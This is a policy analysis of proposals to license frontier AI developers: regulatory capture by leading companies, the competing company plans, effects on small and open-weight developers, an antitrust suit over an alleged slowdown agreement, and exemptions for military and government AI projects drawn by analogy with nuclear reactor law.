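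OpenAI was already lobbying for lighter rules elsewhere. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had urged European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a year later he was asking Congress to reject such requirements and pay for more testing at the Commerce Department.

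OpenAI moved partway back toward its earlier position in September 2026. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national rules for the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. Lehane also endorsed four California bills and admitted that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of them before the recent jump in AI's abilities. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the company also supported mandatory independent audits. Audits cost money, but developers would not normally have to wait for a model to be approved.

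At about the same time, OpenAI's president was helping to fund a super PAC (which can spend unlimited sums on elections) that wants federal law to override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*). OpenAI also wants an override, but only once Congress has passed a comprehensive federal law. The PAC's campaign could help produce the override without that law.

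The record suggests both self-interest and real concern. In early 2015, before OpenAI existed and Altman had an AI company to protect, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Self-interest better explains OpenAI's later changes of position. It favored a licence when it led the field and no bill was close to passing, and opposed approval requirements when they might have delayed its own products. But these changes are also evidence against the simplest accusation, that OpenAI wanted a licence to shut out its rivals. If it had expected a licence to do that without much burden on itself, it would probably have kept asking for one.

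### What the leading companies want now

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a plan for federal law in June 2026. The table compares OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's framework (2026) and Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Those with the most capable models, threshold not set | Those above 10²⁵ operations that also have over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | At first, those above 10²⁶ operations |
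| Main reviewer | CAISI | Independent evaluators, perhaps later the government | Auditors overseen by an industry-funded body |
| Wait before release | Until CAISI finishes or misses its deadline | None stated | None stated at first |
| Power to block a release | None | Yes, in one of several forms | Not spelled out |
| State laws on the same risks | Federal law replaces them | Federal law replaces them only if it is strict enough | Federal government should lead |

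None of the plans would require permission before training. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) contrasts the plan's powerless evaluator with the blocking power that Anthropic wants. But one of the optional safeguards in Anthropic's plan would weaken that power by stopping the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. The agency could then block a model only if the developer or an outside evaluator had found the risk too high, or if someone had broken the rules for reports and evaluations.

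The industry-funded body Google proposes would have company representatives on its board and could base safety rules on the industry's best practices. Companies could respond to an auditor's findings before the report was final, and the public would not see the report. Gondwe (2026, *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*) objects that the companies would help fund, inform and govern their own regulator. Google also wants the board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race", and Gondwe fears this would make caution look like a threat to the country.

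Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later proposed a stricter plan. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of selling in the United States.

Each June plan would suit the company that wrote it fairly well. OpenAI would keep the final say over whether to release a model, Google could build on its existing safety framework, and Anthropic already publishes the kind of risk report its plan would require. The proposals could still be sound, since a company that has tried a safety measure may have good reasons to recommend it.

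### How a licence could protect the leaders

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gives the classic account of why companies might want regulation. A rule can make a few companies a lot of money while costing each consumer very little, so the companies work harder to shape it. Stigler argued that industries with enough political power will seek to control whether new rivals can enter. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start since the board's creation in 1938. Regulators do not always favor established companies, however. American drug and nuclear regulators imposed heavy costs on those in their industries.

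Licensing can favor large companies even if the regulator is honest, because much of the cost of an application does not depend on the applicant's size. A $50 million application would take 0.5% of a $10 billion annual budget but 25% of a $200 million one. To recover that cost, a company with 50 million customers would have to charge each one $1 more, while a company with 200,000 customers would have to charge each one $250 more.

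Waiting is also harder for a newcomer. An established company can sell its approved models during a three-month review, but a company with no approved model has no such income. If the newcomer spends $200 million a year, a three-month wait costs it another $50 million.

Companies can also gain an advantage by influencing the standard. Suppose the rules require developers to monitor the written reasoning of their models. A company whose models reason in ordinary language could comply easily, but a newcomer with a different design would have to prove that another method was as good. According to CSIS, American states have passed modest laws that mirror industry practice, while heavier ones have failed. New York legislators removed compulsory third-party evaluation from their frontier AI bill after fierce opposition, and California legislators added the same requirement to their bill but later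 dropped it. These changes spared the leading companies an expense but did not obviously keep newcomers out.

Regulators may hesitate to anger companies that could hire them later. Bien and Prasad (2016) followed 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs and found that 15 of the 26 who left the agency went on to work or consult for drug companies. That doesn't show they had been lenient, and a reviewer might impress future employers by being demanding. The temptation to be lenient could be stronger in AI, where companies pay far more than the government and employ much of the talent.

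The companies also control most of the information. Nguyen and colleagues note that each company now decides whether to give evaluators access to its models, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. An evaluator who publishes harsh findings might lose access to the next model. A regulator with legal powers could demand access, but it would still need the company's engineers to explain what it saw.

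### What the evidence shows

Carpenter and co-authors found in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010) that the first drugs for a disease tended to get through FDA review faster than later ones. This advantage can arise without regulatory capture. Patients who have no treatment press the agency hard for a decision. Once they have a treatment, the pressure eases and the agency can take longer to review the next drug.

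AI regulators might do the opposite. They would probably examine the first model with a dangerous new ability most closely, and later applicants could point out that an equally capable model was already on sale. Established companies would still benefit from their experience of earlier reviews, as Altman expected OpenAI to after GPT-5.6.

The best direct study of AI companies' influence is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), for which Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and two co-authors interviewed 17 policy experts. Fifteen of the experts said companies set the agenda, meaning that they influence which problems officials work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The interviews show what informed observers believe, but they don't measure how much the companies changed any law.

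The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules, lopsided rules or no rules. OpenAI's record since 2023 fits that worry better than it fits Stigler's picture of an industry using the government to keep rivals out. People who want licensing to slow AI should therefore worry at least as much about companies weakening it as about companies using it against competitors.

### Would small companies and open models suffer?

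Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies. Many products would then depend on the same models, so a single flaw could affect them all. They also doubted that licensing could prevent misuse for long, because the cost of building a model of a given ability keeps falling. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and co-authors also warn that licensing could reduce competition, and doubt that regulators have the expertise and standards to run a licensing system well.

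A high threshold addresses much of the concern about small companies. Under Anthropic's criteria, a developer with a $200 million budget and $100 million in revenue would be exempt. One that had just passed $500 million in revenue would spend just under 10% of it on a $50 million application. That is still a lot, and some companies might stay below the threshold or sell themselves to a larger rival to avoid the cost.

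A threshold based only on compute protects small companies less over time, as training gets cheaper. On Salvador's figures, better chips alone would cut the cost of training with 10²⁶ operations to about $38 million by 2028. A company with a $200 million budget could then afford such a training run and would need a licence for it, even though the model might be far behind the frontier.

Supporters can also reply that most companies are already shut out of the frontier because they can't raise the money for chips. If a training run costs $1 billion, a $50 million application adds 5%, which is unlikely to decide whether a new company can compete. The leaders would also submit the most applications and have the most revenue at stake while they waited. So licensing would probably make an already concentrated market somewhat more concentrated, unless it also covered cheap models.

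Developers of open-weight models have a stronger complaint. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture regulation of the industry. Meta gave away the weights of its models, so it had a commercial interest in the dispute too.

The main obstacle for developers of open models is their lack of control after release, rather than money. They can't withdraw a published model or monitor how people use it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. If a licence required any of those controls, an open model could not pass, even if an equally capable closed one could. Businesses would lose a cheaper alternative they can run on their own machines, and outside scientists would lose a model they can examine in detail.

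Treating open and closed models differently could still be justified, because a safeguard that users can remove offers little protection against someone who wants to make a biological weapon. A fair regulator would apply the same limit on expected harm to both and judge each model on the evidence. That rule could allow open models with limited abilities while excluding very dangerous ones.

Lehane says that frontier rules should not indirectly restrict open weights, because most open models compete on cost and control and are not at the frontier. That is less true of the strongest Chinese open models, such as Kimi K3. An American ban on publishing comparable weights would hurt American open developers, while Chinese models would remain available for download.

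### What capture would do to the pace

Suppose a leading company and a newcomer each produce a new generation of models every 12 months, and the law makes each wait three months for a review before starting the next one. Both slow by 20%. If the leader persuades the regulator to review its models in two weeks, it slows by only 4%. If the newcomer's review grows to 12 months, the newcomer slows by 50%. The law would then slow the newcomer a great deal but hardly slow the frontier, because the leader sets the pace there.

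Shutting out newcomers could slow the leaders indirectly. Anthropic was a new company in 2021 and is now among the leaders, so a licence that had kept it out would have removed a source of pressure on OpenAI and Google. A leader with no close competitors can spend longer on safety, but it can also charge higher prices and put the extra profit into research. Nobody has good evidence about which effect would be larger, so it would be unwise to rely on a licensing system captured by established companies for a slowdown.

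If only a few companies were left at the frontier, they could more easily agree to slow down together, but such an agreement might be illegal.

### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown agreement

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make these products in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent other subscribers across the country.

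Most of the alleged coordination happened in public. On September 12 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed agreement the same day. The complaint also cites the July statement in which company employees described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself and don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

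American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs' first difficulty is showing that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behavior by competitors is not enough by itself. Here the plaintiffs can point to public statements of support, but praising a rival's proposal is different from promising to follow it. They would also have to show that subscribers got less than they otherwise would have.

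If the court found an agreement, the companies could not rely on safety as a general defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument. Amodei anticipated this problem and wrote that the government should mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them.

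Lobbying for a licensing law is much safer legally than privately agreeing to slow down. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors have generally been free to lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. If Congress then required every developer to wait for approval, the delay would come from the law rather than a private agreement. Companies that sincerely want to slow down therefore have a good reason to seek licensing, but the same protection covers companies that want it to exclude competitors.

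### Safeguards against capture

Scaling fees by company size is easy but would help only a little. Suppose the $50 million cost of an application consists of a $5 million fee and $45 million of work on the evidence. If the regulator waived the fee for a company with a $200 million budget, the evidence would still cost it 22.5% of its budget. Shared tests would help newcomers more. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the industry should pay for common testing tools, but that only money from outside the industry should fund the writing of safety standards. They compare a regulator funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took their fees from the companies whose debt they rated.

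Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund, requiring them to wait before taking jobs with developers, and randomly assigning highly rated evaluators in important cases. Random assignment would stop a developer from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Waiting periods are harder to get right, because a long one could discourage the few qualified people from working for the regulator.

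Rules about who makes the decisions would also help. Gondwe wants representatives of the public to hold a majority on the regulator's board. Nguyen and colleagues warn that even such a majority can drift toward the industry as its members' interests change. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would have the government make the final decision on standards, partly because all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety commitments or found ways around them. Outside advisers could challenge a regulator that had grown too close to the companies, as long as the advisers disclosed their shares, research grants and consulting work.

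A regulator should also publish the date of every application and decision, with a summary of the reasons. Outsiders could then see whether leading companies got faster reviews for similar models. With only about a dozen decisions a year, they could not easily tell favoritism from chance or differences in risk, so the written reasons would be more useful than average review times. Google's confidential audit reports would make such checks much harder.

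Public records would be more useful if lawmakers let competitors and public-interest groups use them to challenge approvals in court, much as opponents of nuclear plants did in the 1970s. Applicants have good reason to appeal refusals but not overly lenient approvals. Allowing outside challenges would make it riskier for a regulator to favor a leading company, but rivals could also use the lawsuits to delay a safe model.

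## Government AI projects outside the licence

Even an honest and well-staffed regulator can't slow a project it has no power to review. American nuclear law has allowed such projects since 1954. A company needs a licence for a civilian power reactor, but the military and the Energy Department can build reactors for themselves without one. AI laws could create the same gap, sometimes by accident.

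### Reactors without a civilian licence

The Atomic Energy Act, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, excludes some government reactors from licensing. The Defense Department can acquire a reactor for military purposes without a licence, and the department "or a contractor thereof" can use it without one. The Act also exempts facilities that companies build or run "under contract with and for the account of the Commission". The Commission was the Atomic Energy Commission, whose reactors now belong to the Energy Department.

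The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) words the military exemption a little more narrowly in the eCFR's *Exceptions and exemptions from licensing requirements*. A contractor using a military reactor must be working "for the account of" the Defense Department, so a defense contract for something else is not enough. The same rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, lets the Energy Department's main contractors process nuclear material without a licence at a "government-owned or controlled site".

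A 1974 law requires the Energy Department to get an NRC licence for a new demonstration reactor if the reactor supplies an electric utility or is meant to show that a design is ready for commercial use. The purpose of a government reactor can therefore determine whether the NRC reviews it.

The departments review their exempt reactors themselves, with mixed results. The Navy has run reactors since 1955 and reports no reactor accidents. A single director, who serves for eight years, is responsible for them from design to disposal. The Navy also shows new designs to the NRC and its independent safety committee, although neither can refuse a licence. The Army had the only fatal reactor accident in American history. In January 1961 an operator at a small Army reactor in Idaho pulled a control rod too far out, and the explosion killed all three people on duty.

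### A faster route for new reactors

In May 2025 President Trump used the exempt departments to get new reactors built sooner. His order, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025), requires a reactor "regulated by the United States Army" to be running at a domestic base by September 30, 2028. The Energy Secretary must also use every available legal power to approve privately funded reactors on the department's land, partly to power AI data centers. The first should be running within 30 months, by late November 2027. The order offers such projects at least 20 metric tons of government nuclear fuel and directs the Secretary to begin designating some AI data centers as "critical defense facilities".

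A second order, on test reactors, finds that advanced reactors under sufficient Energy Department control are "for research purposes" for now, and so fall within the department's jurisdiction, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). This finding matters because of the 1974 rule on demonstration reactors. The companies involved hope to sell their designs, so their research is hard to distinguish from commercial demonstration. The order also directs the department to "eliminate or expedite" its environmental reviews (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025).

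The exemption can then make the civilian review easier. A third order, issued the same day, directs the NRC to create a faster approval path for designs that either department has tested and found safe. Under the order, the NRC should consider the new risks of civilian use without reopening questions the department has settled. This avoids duplicate work, but carries any mistakes in the department's review into the civilian system.

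### Do the AI texts bind the government?

The European Union's AI Act explicitly excludes AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so a private contractor gets the same exclusion as a defense ministry. According to the Act's preamble, a military system comes under the rules if someone also uses it for civilian purposes, even temporarily. The EU had a constitutional reason for the exclusion, because its treaties leave national security to the member states, a restriction that the US Congress does not face.

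None of the American proposals examined here has a comparable clause, but the Pentagon may still be exempt, because American courts presume that the word "person" in a federal law excludes the government unless Congress indicates otherwise. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), for example, the Supreme Court held that the Postal Service was not a "person" who could use a new procedure for challenging patents.

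A court would probably conclude that Romney's S. 5616, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, does not cover federal agencies. The bill defines "Executive agency" separately from "person" and uses the term for the bodies that would help with reviews. Its daily fines and prison terms also fit companies and their staff better than government departments. There is some support for including agencies, because the bill defines a person as "an individual or entity" and an agency is an entity in ordinary English.

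The bill would cover government contractors, since a company is plainly an entity. It makes no exception for classified work, and it defines deployment as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer". That definition fits supplying a model to the Pentagon as well as selling it to the public.

Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 leaves "person" undefined, which makes it even less likely to bind an agency. The U.S. Senate text applies to developers whose systems are "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". A contractor could argue that a model for planning military operations is not for use in commerce, and the government could reply that selling the model across state lines is commerce. Secrecy would be a poor excuse for staying out of the bill's testing program, because the Energy Department would run it and the tests would be classified.

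The same bill would have the department consider "potential nationalization" of superintelligence projects. If the government took over a developer, the project might no longer belong to a "person", so the duty to take part in testing could end when the danger was greatest.

Sanders and Casar say that under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, "no person or entity may develop or deploy" a superintelligence. Their summary does not mention agencies, contractors or classified projects. Stan says the charter requirement applies to "any company that builds or sells advanced AI", which would include a defense contractor but not clearly the Defense Department. The "corporate death penalty" could not apply to a department.

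The sponsors cite the nuclear weapons law as a precedent for the bill's prison terms, but it is an awkward precedent for a complete ban because it forbids private citizens to make nuclear weapons while the government keeps thousands of them. If Congress wants to ban superintelligence for everyone, it should state in the bill that the ban covers federal agencies.

### A contractor with a model to sell

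Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations under a defense contract. It delivers the model to the Pentagon, then wants to sell it to the public. The company needs different things at each step under each text (the EU row assumes a European defense ministry as the customer):

| | Before training | Before military delivery | Before public sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Nothing | Nothing, if the use is exclusively military | No licence, but the usual duties for general-purpose models |
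| S. 5616 | No licence | Tests and notice, with a possible veto | Tests and notice, with a possible veto |
| S. 2938 | Participation in testing, if the model is for use in commerce | The same | Participation in testing, but no approval |
| Sanders and Casar | Charter and a submitted plan, once the pause ends | Charter, with final approval only if this counts as public deployment | Final approval |

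S. 5616 has gaps even for contractors. It covers only models "accessible to users in the United States", so a model used solely at a base in Germany might fall outside it. A contractor might also avoid deploying a model by keeping it on its own machines and having its own staff use it to answer the Pentagon's questions.

Under Sanders and Casar's bill, whether a contractor could keep training during the general pause depends on whether it needs permission for defense work. Roll Call reports that firms would submit their plans before development, which suggests that contractors would too. If the new department or a court exempted military projects anyway, the contractor could keep training. In the slow case described earlier, where the pause lasts 45 months, it could train three more generations of models while its rivals waited. It would still need approval to sell a model to the public,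 but it would have a far better one to submit.

A release gate can still keep a model trained for an exempt government project from reaching the public. A training gate is less useful, because the company has already trained the model and can learn from it. Even if the regulator refused a public release, the company could use the model to generate training data for a smaller commercial one. If the smaller model stayed below the compute threshold, the company wouldn't need approval for it.

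The wording of a contractor exemption would matter a great deal. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and the Pentagon contributes $200 million. If the law exempted any model used under a defense contract, the government could free the whole run from licensing for a fifth of the cost. The NRC's phrase "for the account of" would be a better starting point, since the company is running most of this project for itself. Lawmakers could go further and end the exemption as soon as the company used the model, its outputs or its weights for anything other than the defense contract.

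### How mixed public and private work already is

The Genesis Mission makes it hard to say which projects belong to the government. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The Energy Department is supposed to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data, train scientific models on them and build AI agents to automate research. Within a month the department had signed agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

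Outside operators, some of them universities and others companies, run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. A Honeywell subsidiary, for example, runs Sandia, which works on nuclear weapons. The operators would probably be "persons" under the Senate bills, but the department owns the laboratories and would presumably argue that the projects were its own.

The US Department of Energy could soon train a frontier-sized model on its own machines. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a planned computer with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory. At 40% of its theoretical speed, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 13 days. But the biggest private data centers are several times larger, so a government that wanted to lead the field would still need the companies. Exempting contractors from the licence would therefore affect the pace of development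 more than exempting the agencies themselves.

Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would test companies' models while building its own, a dual role like the one the Atomic Energy Commission once had.

The Defense Department has mostly bought access to models that companies also sell to the public. In the summer of 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It then had a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that fire without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was demanding unrestricted access to AI companies' models, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). In March 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

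The dispute was about use, so a licence to train a model would not have settled it, but it shows how much pressure a military customer can put on a developer. If a law exempted defense work, the contractor's own conditions might be the main outside limit on a project, and other contractors have now seen what can happen to a company that insists on such conditions. Hegseth's side also argues, reasonably, that elected officials should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Limits set by legislation would meet that objection better than limits a company writes into a contract.

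### The case for an exemption

Secrecy is the most obvious reason to exempt military projects, but it is an argument for a secret review rather than an exemption. A licence application would describe a model's abilities, training data and weaknesses, all of which would be useful to foreign spies, so public hearings like those for reactors would be out of the question. The government already has people at CAISI and the National Security Agency who could review applications in secret.

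The argument that some government projects are too urgent to wait for approval is harder to answer. If a hostile country were using a new model to break into American power grids, the military could not wait three months for permission to build a defense. Most projects are less urgent, though, and a law can provide for emergencies without exempting every government project.

The third argument concerns who is in charge. A military commander answers through the Defense Secretary to the president, but under S. 5616 a Commerce Department official could block the delivery of a model to that commander. Because the veto covers cyber risks, the official might have to consider blocking a model for its skill at hacking, which may be the reason the Pentagon wants it. A civilian regulator would need a different test for such a model. It could ask whether the military could control the model and protect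 it from theft, and let commanders judge its usefulness as a weapon.

Congress can still set limits, because the Constitution lets it make rules for the armed forces. In practice, a president who strongly wanted a project could usually replace a Commerce official who blocked it.

### The case against

Government funding doesn't make a model easier to control. A military model may be more dangerous than a commercial one, since it could have fewer safeguards, more training in hacking and a connection to weapons. Isolated networks and security clearances reduce the risk of theft and make escape harder, but they don't help if the military deliberately connects the model to outside systems or if the model follows its instructions badly. Casar told Roll Call that letting companies rely on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry", but federal departments regulate their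 own reactors in roughly that way.

An exemption would also give companies facing a long review a reason to look for a military customer, and an administration that disliked the licensing law could give them contracts. The 2025 nuclear orders show that a president can use exempt departments this way openly, without asking Congress to change the Act.

Exempting government projects could have a large effect on the pace of AI development. If a licence slowed every company by 20% while an exempt project with similar staff and chips continued at full speed, the most capable model in the country would improve as fast as before, although the public would see slower progress. Researchers and chips might also move to the exempt project, which would speed it up.

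American negotiators could hardly persuade China that they wanted a slowdown if the Pentagon was still training the largest models it could. Chinese officials might reasonably see the civilian licence as a way to move AI development under military control. Exempting government projects could therefore turn a race between companies into one between governments, which might be harder to stop because neither side could easily inspect the other's secret projects.

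### Between full exemption and an ordinary licence

The least disruptive reform would be to give some of the regulator's staff security clearances and let them review secret projects. S. 5616 would make this fairly easy, because it would require eight bodies, including the National Security Agency and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to each lend the new office at least one employee for a year or more. These employees would know how to handle secrets, but they might hesitate to criticize a project run by the agency they would return to, so the regulator would also need permanent staff with clearances.

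Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the reviewers could refuse permission. The NRC can only advise the Navy on its reactors, and this seems to have worked because the Navy has its own strong safety organization. The military has no comparable organization for AI, nor decades of experience with it. Allowing the reviewers to refuse, and only the president to overrule them in writing, would give them more influence while respecting the chain of command.

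A second option is a separate military standard, parts of which Congress has begun to consider. S. 4656, whose text is on govinfo, defines a class of contractors that develop or provide frontier models for the Defense Department. Its definition of a covered contract includes training, fine-tuning and hosting, so rules built on it could apply well before a model is delivered. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act focuses on use and, Gizmodo reports, would give a human commander the final say over what autonomous weapons do, require detailed records and protect whistleblowers. Axios reported that Schiff was considering attaching his proposals to the annual defense bill. Rules about weapons would not slow the training of a model, so a military standard meant to control the pace of development would need its own approval step for training.

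The Army and Navy reactors show that a separate standard can work well or badly. Much depends on whether the people who enforce it can delay a project their superiors want. An office that reported to the general responsible for delivering the model would find it hard to do so.

The third option is a temporary waiver, which American environmental law already uses. Under the Clean Air Act, federal facilities must obey pollution rules "to the same extent as any nongovernmental entity". The president can exempt one for up to a year if doing so is in the "paramount interest of the United States", and must report the exemptions and the reasons for them to Congress each January. An AI law could copy both the general rule, which would remove the doubt about whether "person" includes an agency, and the exemption, which would allow for emergencies.

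Waivers can become routine. Since 1995, presidents have repeatedly renewed a similar exemption from hazardous waste law for a secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada (Area 51). A one-year waiver could also cover three training runs in a row if each took four months. It would be safer to grant a waiver for a single run and require a full review before anyone used the finished model to build another. A secret report to the intelligence and armed services committees could list the amount of compute, the contractor's name and the reason for the waiver, so that Congress would at least know how much frontier development was happening outside the licence.
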